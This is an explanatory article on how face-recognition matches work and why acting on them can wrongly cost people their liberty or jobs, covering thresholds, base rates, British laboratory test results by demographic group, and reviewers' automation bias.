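# Acting on a face-recognition match: what users owe people whose job or liberty is at stake

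## What a face-recognition result says and who must decide what to do with it

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and rates how alike they are. Police use it to try to identify people in recordings. Employers and gig-work platforms for couriers and drivers use it to check that the person applying or logging in is the person on file. The comparison is often right, but when someone acts on a wrong one, an innocent person can go to jail or a worker can lose an income. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, put the number at over a dozen that June.

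The term "facial recognition" also covers software that guesses a person's age, sex or mood, including products that score an applicant's expressions in a video interview. That is a separate subject. A fingerprint or passport can usually settle whether two photographs show the same person, but no document can verify a judgment that an applicant looked keen enough.

### How two photographs become a match

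*Rekognition face matching*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how the face-comparison service that AWS sells works. The software finds the face in each of two images, crops the head and turns it upright. It then converts each crop into a list of numbers, called a face vector or template. Finally, it compares the two lists and returns a similarity score from 0 (hardly alike) to 100 (very alike).

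The result depends mostly on how the software converts faces into numbers, which it learns from examples. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, developers feed pairs of photographs to a neural network, a program with tens of millions of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values to raise the score when a pair shows the same person and lower it when the pair shows two different people. After enough pairs, the network gives similar vectors to pictures of one person taken years apart or in different light, even for faces that were not among the examples.

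The software compares faces imperfectly. According to AWS, lighting, head angle, poor focus, low resolution, hats or hands covering the face, expression, make-up and sunburn can all interfere. Two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes may look the same in the same sunglasses. The software bases its score only on the two images, so the score does not reflect where the person was that day or whether she has a sister.

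A score becomes a match only when somebody picks a threshold. A pair of faces that scores 96 is a match if the threshold is 95 but not if it is 99. AWS gives 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for sorting pictures in albums and films. After a test of Rekognition produced 28 wrong matches among 535 members of Congress, Amazon replied that the default setting of 80% did not suit public safety work and that it recommended 99% where accuracy matters, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Amazon had an obvious interest in blaming the setting, but AWS is right when it says elsewhere that the number of misidentifications follows directly from the threshold. AWS also notes that the customer selects the threshold, and leaving the default in place counts as selecting it.

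A similarity score of 99 does not mean a 99% chance that the two images show the same person, though the percent sign and the phrase "confidence threshold" in Amazon's reply invite that reading. Each vendor has its own scale, so to compare four commercial algorithms in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to work out which threshold produced a given error rate for each one. More importantly, the chance that a match is right depends on things outside the two images, such as how many other faces the software searched and whether the right person was among them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even when software reports a "confidence level", the figure may not correspond to the true probability. A casino's system reportedly matched the wrong man, Jason Killinger, with 100 percent certainty, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit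 alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts.

### A courier's selfie and a still from a shop camera

NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, distinguishes verifying that someone is who they claim to be from identifying a person by searching a database of photographs. The same software may do both, but the user learns something very different in each case.

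When a courier opens a delivery app at the start of a shift, the app asks for a selfie. The software compares this probe image with one reference, the photograph on her account. This is verification, or one-to-one comparison, and it produces a single score that either meets the threshold or doesn't. The courier cooperates by facing the camera, and she wants the check to succeed, but the image may still be poor. AWS expects the same software to have different error rates when someone unlocks a phone with a sharp, well-lit selfie and when a doorway camera at a building entrance takes a darker, blurrier image. A selfie the courier takes at night in the rain is probably closer to the doorway image.

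A police officer with a recording of a shop theft has no claimed identity to check, and the thief did not pose for the camera. The officer picks a frame, perhaps crops or brightens it, and chooses a gallery to search. NACDL's *Facial Recognition Primer*, a guide from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, lists booking photographs, driving licences, passport pictures and images from the internet as possible galleries. The software compares the probe image with every template in the gallery and returns a candidate list, which an officer or analyst then reviews. This is called identification, or one-to-many search. NACDL stresses that people make several of these choices and that each can introduce error, including the choice to edit the image, which changes the search's reliability unpredictably.

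A search can also fail because the thief is not in the gallery, which cannot happen with the selfie check. Some systems will then report no match, but a system set to return the nearest faces will still return them, and every one will be the wrong person. The software only ranks the people on such a list by resemblance, and it is an officer who calls one of them a match.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the right person, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks enough like him to clear the threshold. Edakoth and colleagues note that identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false matches. A threshold that works well for the courier's app may be far too low for identifying a suspect in the shop theft.

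### Which error does the harm

A false match occurs when the software reports two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it reports two images of one person as different people. For a threshold *t*, testers measure the two errors over large sets of pairs whose true answer they know:

$$\text{false match rate}(t) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring above } t}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

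$$\text{false non-match rate}(t) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring at or below } t}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

Raising *t* lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, because some photographs of two different people look more alike than some photographs of the same person. AWS says its software cannot be both highly sensitive to the small differences between identical twins and able to ignore how make-up changes the look of a cheekbone. Somebody therefore has to decide which error is worse. AWS leaves that decision to the customer, and advises collecting representative pairs of images, labelling them, and trying thresholds until the errors are tolerable.

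In the shop case, a false match is usually worse than a false non-match. It implicates someone who had no connection to the theft and doesn't know about the search until an officer arrives, and it can put him in jail. A false non-match leaves the thief unidentified, which is a real loss to the shopkeeper, but the police can still use other methods.

For the courier, by contrast, the more harmful error is a false non-match. It makes her look like an impostor on her own account, and she cannot work until somebody corrects it. A false match lets another person deliver on her account, which is mainly a problem for the platform and its customers.

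This pattern does not hold when an employer searches a gallery instead of checking a claimed identity. Suppose a recruitment agency compares an applicant's photograph with pictures of people with convictions, or of workers it has dismissed, and the software returns somebody else's record. The applicant loses the job because of a false match and may never learn why. A platform that searches its own accounts for duplicates can make the same mistake with two couriers who look alike, and suspend both. Police searches are also an exception when a false non-match harms an innocent person. If the software misses the true offender's photograph, the candidate list contains only innocent people, and a reviewer who expects to find the offender there may settle on one of them.

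### Who the user is

The user is the police force, employer, platform or official that arrests, refuses, suspends or clears someone because of the result. EU law calls the user a "deployer". The vendor is the company that built the software.

A police force that acts on a match is a user of face recognition, even if it doesn't own the software or run the search. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes the case of Angela Lipps, in which a detective in Fargo, North Dakota, sought a warrant using a match that police in neighbouring West Fargo had given him. Fargo had no face-recognition software and no written policy on the technology. The city stresses in its defence that other agencies ran the searches, and it denies that anyone broke the law or relied on the match alone. The court has yet to rule. Whatever it decides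 about liability, the Fargo detective made the decision to seek the warrant. A force that receives a name from its neighbour faces the same decision as the force that ran the search, and may know less about the image, the gallery and the score.

The decision is the user's partly because of how the software works. AWS states that the customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two faces match, by setting a threshold, having a person judge, or both. Where a platform suspends accounts automatically, whoever set the threshold and tied suspension to it made the decision. The user also has information that the vendor lacks. The police can find out where a suspect was, and a platform has its courier's delivery records and telephone number. The vendor of a search tool typically has a photograph and a score, and it has no power to arrest or dismiss anyone.

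Vendors write this division of labour into their contracts. Clearview AI sells government agencies searches of more than 50 billion images from the public internet. Its March 2026 terms appear in the *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), in which the City of North Port, Florida, proposes to renew its police department's subscription. Under those terms, search results are "indicative", and the customer receives them "solely as an investigative lead", which it must verify through further research before relying on it for any legal purpose. Clearview provides instruction in operating the product, but the customer must supply any other policies and training that lawful use requires. Clearview gives no warranty of accuracy and caps its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months; North Port's payment for the first year is $11,400.

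The terms also forbid using the product as a factor in deciding whether someone is eligible for employment. Private employers should not have access, because Clearview sells only for official government purposes, but the clause does cover applicants to police departments.

The same packet contains a sworn statement in which Clearview's chief legal officer claims "greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in NIST's tests. A footnote limits the claim to visa, border, webcam and booking photographs, which leaves out stills from shop cameras. Clearview also concedes in its terms that performance in the field can differ from test results. An officer who had seen only the accuracy claim would not know about these limits.

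In *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence*, AWS tells public safety agencies to use Rekognition only to narrow the field for further human analysis. It has since imposed a moratorium that bars police from using its face comparison in criminal investigations. It advises customers in general to have people review, where appropriate, decisions that affect a person's rights or access to essential services.

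Police bodies with no product to sell have reached the same position, which matters because readers could reasonably discount disclaimers that protect the companies that wrote them. The ACLU of Minnesota quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and a 2019 Detroit police policy under which a result is not a positive identification. A federal judge in Kentucky similarly held in November 2026 that an uncorroborated conclusion by AI cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

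NACDL observes that most agencies use the phrase "investigative lead" but rarely define how much further evidence an officer needs or how independent that evidence must be. In practice, an officer can look at the two photographs, agree with the software and count that as confirmation.

Vendors should still be held accountable for their products. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar measured accuracy, a difference that users cannot see in a benchmark or fix themselves. Vendors also choose the defaults and write the advertising, but none of this gives them a say in whether to arrest a particular person.

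### The four parts of the duty

Before acting on a result, a user should know how often such results are wrong, have someone review the images independently, corroborate the match with other evidence, and give the person identified a chance to respond. Each step catches errors that the others miss.

Users need to know the error rate for the images and gallery in question. AWS cites an outside laboratory, iBeta, which found that at a threshold of 95 Rekognition correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of different-person pairs in each of six demographic groups. The laboratory used sharp, well-lit, unobstructed photographs. The result is encouraging for a well-run selfie check but gives almost no guidance about a hooded person on a shop camera, which is why AWS tells customers to test the software on their own material.

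An independent review is one in which the reviewer reaches a view of the faces without leaning on the software or on the rest of the file. Two habits of mind work against this:

- Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors pass unnoticed. A support agent who opens a courier's case under the heading "face mismatch" will look for differences between the photographs, and will find some.
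- Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information about a person changes how alike two faces seem. A reviewer who has read that one candidate has a conviction for theft may find his face closer to the thief's than she would have done without the record.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a false match. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often better than people at matching faces and makes its mistakes on the hard cases, where a person may be unable to correct them. Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained reviewers who did not see the algorithm's answer, and they caught about 80% of false matches at the strictest setting. Reviewers who do see the answer may miss more.

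A face-recognition match needs corroboration because comparing faces cannot distinguish a culprit from his double. Independent corroboration links the person to the event through something other than resemblance to the probe image, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or the stolen goods. A second officer's agreement that the faces look alike adds very little, since the software picked the candidate for that resemblance.

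The person whose face was compared often knows the fact that settles the matter. She may have a twin, she may have been at work in another state, or the photograph on her account may be eight years old. A platform can ask a courier for a new selfie or a video call before suspending her. Police cannot always question a suspect before an arrest, but they can promptly check what he tells them afterwards. People can contest a face comparison only if they know it took place. NACDL warns that some defendants may have pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit without learning that a face-recognition search had produced their names.

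## Estimating how likely a match is to be wrong

To judge how likely a candidate is to be the wrong person, an officer needs to know more than the similarity score. Before a search, the officer should ask:

- Is the probe image the original, and is it sharp enough to show this person's features?
- Whose photographs are in the gallery, and is there any reason to think the culprit's is among them?
- What threshold applies, and how often does the software match strangers at that threshold?

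When the results come back, the officer should also ask:

- How many faces did the software search to find this one?
- Could the same list have come back if the culprit were not in the gallery at all?

An officer who receives only a name from another force should put these questions to whoever ran the search.

### The probe image

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Their probe images typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's face-search software.

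An image can lose detail between the camera and the search. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) describes operators who copied faces with a screen-snipping tool instead of the database's own tool for probe images, and who had to keep files under 500 kilobytes. A snip contains only the pixels shown on the monitor. Anyone who later wants to know what the software compared needs to see both the snip and the recording.

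The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* covers London officers' searches of recorded images, which British police call retrospective facial recognition. Officers must use the most recent or most suitable image they hold, and it must be good enough to have some chance of producing a real match. They must first try less intrusive methods, such as asking colleagues whether they know the face, unless those methods are unworkable or the case is urgent. They also may not routinely repeat a search against the same photographs without a reason, such as a better image or new intelligence. This last rule lowers the chance of a false match, because every extra frame or crop gives strangers another chance to score above the threshold.

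There is less guidance on edited images. The *Model Face Recognition Use Policy* in Perpetual Line-Up, a report by researchers at Georgetown University's law centre, would let trained examiners decide whether an image is suitable and enhance it before searching. The Metropolitan Police's policy has no rule on editing. The kind of edit matters a good deal, because drawing in a hidden eye or closing an open mouth adds features the camera didn't record, while cropping or brightening does not.

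A witness and an operator assemble a composite, or photofit, from the witness's memory, so it contains no photographed features of the culprit. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group, said in March that at least one police force was searching with photofits, and that experts had told the group recognition rates for them were very poor. When a member of Parliament asked what guidance applied, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, pointed to general standards on image quality and to the requirement that officers review and corroborate any match. She did not mention a ban, and said individual forces remain responsible for their own policies.

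Police have also searched with a photograph of someone other than the suspect. New York officers uploaded a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because a witness had described a suspect who looked like him, and they later arrested a man the search had returned. The Georgetown researchers uncovered the case in 2019, according to a news story preserved in techyes' *Nypd facial recognition altered faces privacy*.

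No published error rate applies to a search with a photofit or an actor's portrait. Testers measure how well software matches two photographs of the same person, and neither of these is a photograph of the culprit. Even software that works perfectly will return whoever most resembles the photofit or the actor, so officers should not search with either. If they crop or brighten a real image, they should keep the original, record each change and search with the unedited version too. They should be more doubtful of a match that appears only after editing.

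### Who is in the gallery

The Metropolitan Police has approved only custody photographs as a standing gallery, and normally requires a superintendent's permission to build a temporary one for a particular investigation. The New York police search arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). A first-time offender is unlikely to be in either gallery. The Metropolitan Police tells officers there is little point in searching custody images for someone they know has never been detained.

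Many people in a police gallery have no criminal conviction. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the Police National Database contains large numbers of photographs of innocent people from England and Wales, including children, victims and witnesses. Police Scotland removes its own photographs of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have other convictions.

The most important base rate for a police user is how often the culprit is in the gallery, but it is hard to find. Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the national database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, about 1.5%. The true share of culprits in the gallery may be higher or lower, since some of the 57 may have been wrong and the software may have missed some culprits, perhaps partly because Scottish custody photographs were low-resolution. Still, the figure suggests that a force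 should not assume the culprit is usually present. The Commissioner also found that Police Scotland did not track how many identifications helped an investigation or how many were false, so it could not work out the base rate from its own cases.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Police search an image of a burglar against a gallery of 10 million faces. At the threshold they have chosen, the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every million, so they should expect about 10 false candidates per search. Suppose that the culprit is in the gallery 60% of the time, and that when he is there the software reports him 90% of the time. The share of reported candidates who are the culprit is then

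$$\frac{p \times h}{p \times h + N \times f} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 10} = \frac{0.54}{10.54} \approx 5\%$$

where *p* is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, *h* the chance that the software reports him if he is, *N* the number of faces in the gallery and *f* the false match rate per comparison. Over a hundred such searches, the police would receive 54 correct names and about 1,000 wrong ones.

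Now suppose the police raise the threshold until the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 100 million. It also finds fewer culprits, 80% of those in the gallery. The share of correct candidates rises to 0.48 / 0.58, or about 83%. Over a hundred searches, the police lose six correct names and avoid about 990 wrong ones. Most investigators would accept that, but about one candidate in six is still the wrong person, which is far too many to justify an arrest on the match alone.

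In 40 of the hundred searches the culprit is not in the gallery, so every candidate the software returns is innocent. Those 40 searches return about 400 innocent people at the lower threshold and about four at the higher one. The officer cannot tell from the list that these four came from searches that could not have found the culprit. One of them will be the top-ranked candidate and may look very much like the burglar.

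The chance that a candidate is correct also depends on what else the officer knows, such as how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery. If he is there only 10% of the time, the share of correct candidates at the higher threshold falls from 83% to 44%. A smaller gallery can help. Suppose the police have good reason to think the burglar is local and search 100,000 local photographs at the original, lower threshold. They should expect 0.1 false candidates instead of 10. Even if he is in that gallery only 30% of the time, about 73% of candidates will be right. By contrast, searching 50 billion images from the public internet, roughly the number Clearview advertises, would produce about 500 wrong images even at a false match rate of one in 100 million.

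Officers need to check whether a quoted error rate is per comparison or per search. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested software from the Japanese company NEC in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that at one setting the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces. Each search makes 10,000 comparisons, so the error rate per comparison is about one in 60 million. An officer who mistook that figure for the risk per search would underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

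### What the British tests found

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the national database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some teenage police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the gallery and 3,914 with it removed, to imitate a search for a culprit who is not in the database.

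With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. For searches for people who were not in the gallery, the laboratory measured how often the software returned a wrong match at each threshold.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned, when in the gallery | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
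| Stranger returned, when the person is absent: all | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

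At 0.80, a search for an absent Black woman returned a stranger about one time in ten, while a search for an absent white man almost never did. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The test included only 60 Black women, and the laboratory put the standard error on their 9.9% at 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 15%. Even so, the gap between Black women and white men is much too large to be chance.

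This error puts the stranger whom the software returns at risk. She usually belongs to the same group as the woman in the probe image, who is not in the gallery herself. Black women were about 1% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. When the laboratory weighted its probe images to match those arrests and set the threshold at 0.70, Black women were 9% of the strangers at the top of the list. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the makeup of these lists more than bias in the software does.

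A high threshold also makes the software miss people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90 it returned no strangers for any group, but it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones.

The police had already faced this choice. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only shortly before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025),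 its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many good leads the police lost. If their images had been as clear as the laboratory's, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have removed only about 7% of correct matches, and most of the lost candidates would have been the wrong people. Real camera stills are less clear, so a strict threshold probably also rejects more of the right people. The forces' complaint may have been partly justified, but to show that, they would have needed to count how many of the lost candidates proved to be the culprit.

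The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office summary puts the chance of finding a person who is in the gallery at over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the gallery returned strangers. The Home Office gives no equivalent figure for false candidates, saying only that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

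An individual officer can ask what the threshold is but cannot change it. Jones explained in an earlier written answer, *Police* (March 2026), that one chief constable sets it for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that tests with the same volunteers and photographs produced no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on that product's scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside this range. At a threshold of 2,010, strangers turned up in 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Jones said police still had to test the new system in operation before deciding on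 its rollout.

Some of the improvement may reflect newer software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using a 2020 version, which Cognitec has since updated several times. A user should therefore ask for test results on the version that ran the search, since a newer release from the same vendor may score much better.

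### Why error does not grow in step with the gallery

The national database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's gallery. Multiplying the 2.7% figure at a threshold of 0.80 by a hundred would give nearly three false candidates per search. The invented example used the same kind of multiplication, which is good enough to show that gallery size matters but not to forecast how many false candidates a search will return.

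Most false candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, so the risk of a false match depends mainly on how many such people the gallery contains. Multiplying ignores this because it assumes that every stranger in the gallery has the same small chance of matching. The laboratory's gallery was balanced, with about 30,000 images from each of the six groups in the table. If the national database had the same mix as the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 images of Black women, roughly six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many. The near-zero rate for white men in the test may therefore be a poor guide to searches of the real database, and the published figures don't show whether the gap between groups is narrower or wider there.

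Some people also appear in a gallery more than once. The laboratory's 180,000 images came from about 116,000 people. Having several photographs of a man makes a search more likely to find him if he is the culprit, but if he is innocent, it also makes it more likely that one of them will resemble somebody else.

The assumption fails for close relatives. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their comparison scores fell within the normal range for two images of the same person. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false-match results. If one twin had committed a crime and only the other had been in the gallery, a search would probably have returned the innocent twin with a convincing score.

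Similarly, 3,914 searches without a false candidate are still compatible with a true error rate of around one in 1,300 searches, and the real uncertainty is larger because the searches reused the same 401 faces. That rate is negligible for a gallery of 180,000 but may not be for one of 19 million.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

Police sometimes receive a score that looks like a probability but is only a point on the vendor's scale. In the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida, a poor image produced a "93 percent match". Cognitec's thresholds in the British test ran from 0.70 to 0.90, while Idemia's ran into the thousands, which is too high for a probability.

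The British results show how much the chance that a match is right depends on the base rate. At Cognitec's threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's software found 99% of people who were in the gallery and returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches for people who were not. Using the same formula as before, and counting one stranger for each mistaken search, about 96% of candidates will be right if the culprit is in that gallery 60% of the time, but only about 42% will be if he is there 2% of the time. The software, threshold and gallery are the same in both cases, so no single score the software gives a pair of faces could be the right probability in both.

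An officer wants to know how often people who score this high are strangers. The error comes from answering that with the tester's figure, which is how often strangers score this high.

Even a correct match does not show that the person committed the crime. He may have been a customer who walked past the camera shortly before the theft, or the shop may have pulled the image from the wrong hour of the recording. Comparing faces would not reveal either mistake.

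### From clear photographs to camera stills

NIST runs its tests on much larger galleries than the British laboratory did. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot tests, including one with 12 million people in the gallery. It also claimed to have cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they fit with earlier results. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots* reported that the company was in NIST's top ten for mugshots and visa photographs the year before. However, an officer cannot work out how often a search goes wrong from a ranking, or from a percentage improvement on an unstated figure.

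ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of NEC's algorithms missed the right person in only 0.15% of searches. By itself, this rate is of little use for estimating the risk of wrongful arrest, because it counts people the software failed to find. Police also need the false-positive rate for each demographic group at the threshold they use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner similarly concludes from NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects that a system with a fixed threshold needs both error rates reported for every group.

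These results also come from good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The British laboratory used a wider range of images, including selfies and outdoor phone pictures, and the software still ranked the right person first for nearly all of them. So modern software can match a large, sharp face despite an odd expression or uneven lighting. In the British test, every volunteer's face was in focus, with the eyes visible and about 200 pixels apart. Photographers retook blurred phone pictures. For 28 images that gave strange results, the testers could mark the eyes' positions by hand and run the search again.

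A shop camera near the ceiling may record a face at a small fraction of that size, from above and half covered by a hood. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that algorithms have difficulty picking out distinguishing features when an image has too few pixels. Matching is also harder when the photographs were taken years apart. The volunteers' photographs all came from one collection in 2022, but a custody photograph may be many years older than the crime.

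Poor image quality also changes how well a threshold works. The British laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores for both same-person and different-person pairs, and that users may need to adjust the threshold. A threshold that excluded every false match in the test could reject most correct matches when the police search with doorbell images. If the police then lower it to recover those matches, they enter a range where the laboratory found many false ones. The published tests don't include error rates for real camera stills, so the police have little evidence of how many errors of either kind a threshold will produce.

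A police force could measure how often its software is wrong by using images from old cases in which fingerprints, DNA or other strong evidence later established who the person was. It would search each image twice, first with that person's photographs in the gallery and then with them removed. The first searches would show how often the software finds the culprit at the force's own threshold, and the second how often it returns an innocent person instead. The force would need to include cases in which the software had failed to find the culprit, since a sample of only its successes would overstate its accuracy.

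## How well people catch the software's mistakes

Before police or a platform act on a face-recognition result, a reviewer usually compares the two photographs to check whether the software has matched the wrong person. Reviewers have to judge unfamiliar faces, and they often know what the software decided. Experiments suggest that both conditions make them miss some errors.

### How often people misjudge strangers' faces

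People easily recognise their friends, even in poor photographs, but they are much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. In earlier experiments, their average accuracy was often only 70–80%, where guessing would achieve 50% (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). Error rates can be up to 20% even when the pictures are high-quality and the lighting, pose and expression are similar (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*). Individual scores on the short Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of such pairs, range from 51% to 100% (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*).

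Years of checking faces for a living do not necessarily make people better at it. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained volunteers. German passport officers did beat novices in one study, but those who had served longer did worse, so the officers' initial training may have helped them more than practice.

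Forensic examiners, who compare faces feature by feature as a profession, and "super-recognisers", who have exceptional natural ability, do better on average but still make mistakes. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites research in which professional examiners got about 30% of simulated face-recognition searches wrong. The label "super-recogniser" is also less reliable than it sounds. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 30 police officers who had passed a screening test for this ability. Only three were consistently better than average across three difficult face-matching tests.

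Most reviewers of police searches are not specialists. A 2023 US government audit cited by Stewart and Kukucka found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Training might not have helped them much. Curley and colleagues summarise an analysis of 12 published studies, which found that the training reviewers typically receive produced no overall improvement. In half the studies, the trained group was less accurate.

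A candidate list makes the task harder still, since it is a list of lookalikes. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which people compared a passport applicant with eight candidates from the software and were right less than 70% of the time. Fysh and Bindemann note that the software in this research could reliably find the right person among more than a million, so the staff limited the accuracy of the whole process.

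Reviewers also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, participants missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals. The effect matters most for identity checks, where nearly everyone is who they claim to be and a reviewer may approve hundreds of genuine couriers before she sees an impostor. Police reviewers often face the opposite situation, because most or all of the people on their list are not the person they are looking for.

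### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

Fysh and Bindemann tested whether people can judge a pair of faces independently when an answer is already on the screen. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students, who judged 210 pairs of photographs. Only 15 pairs showed different people. Each pair carried a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved", as if from an automated passport gate. The researchers invented the labels, making 60% of them right and 20% wrong. They told one group to ignore the labels. They told another group that most labels were right but asked them to check each pair carefully.

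Howard and colleagues ran a larger, paper-based version with 376 volunteers. They excluded 33 for misjudging pairs of celebrities, and the rest rated 12 difficult pairs. One group saw only the faces, while the others also saw a verdict, supposedly from a computer or another human. In each group that saw verdicts, half the people saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the verdicts contained no information about the faces.

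| Percentage of pairs judged correctly | Right label | No verdict | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels: same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
| Different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels: same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |
| Howard and colleagues: same person | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Different people | 83 | 81 | 75 |

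Wrong labels lowered accuracy in every row, even when the researchers had told participants to ignore them. The 48% is the most worrying figure for police, because students who were trying to check the labels accepted more than half of the false matches. But it rests on only 90 judgments, three from each student. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment put students in a position similar to that of a reviewer whose software has been right all month. They saw no wrong labels until the last third of the session, and feedback at the start showed them that the labels were right. A wrong label then cut accuracy on mismatched pairs by 39 percentage points, though each student saw only one such pair.

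Some of this reliance was sensible. Three-quarters of Fysh and Bindemann's "same" and "different" labels were right, so a student who was right about 70% of the time had good reason to give them some weight. This may be part of why the effect was smaller in Howard and colleagues' study, where the verdicts were right only half the time.

The two teams disagree about how labels cause errors. Fysh and Bindemann's results could mean that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this explanation with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell pairs apart from her readiness to say "same". If *H* is the share of same-person pairs she calls the same, *F* the share of different-person pairs she calls the same, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

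$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*d′* measures a reviewer's ability to tell whether two faces match, and a lower *c* means she is readier to say "same". *d′* was 1.24 when the software's verdict was "same" and 1.38 when it was "different". That gap is within the margin of error, so it is not a clear sign of distraction, which should have reduced *d′*. The verdicts clearly shifted *c*, from 0.27 with "different" to 0.05 with "same". So a reviewer who sees a "same" verdict can study the faces as closely as before and still need less resemblance to call them a match.

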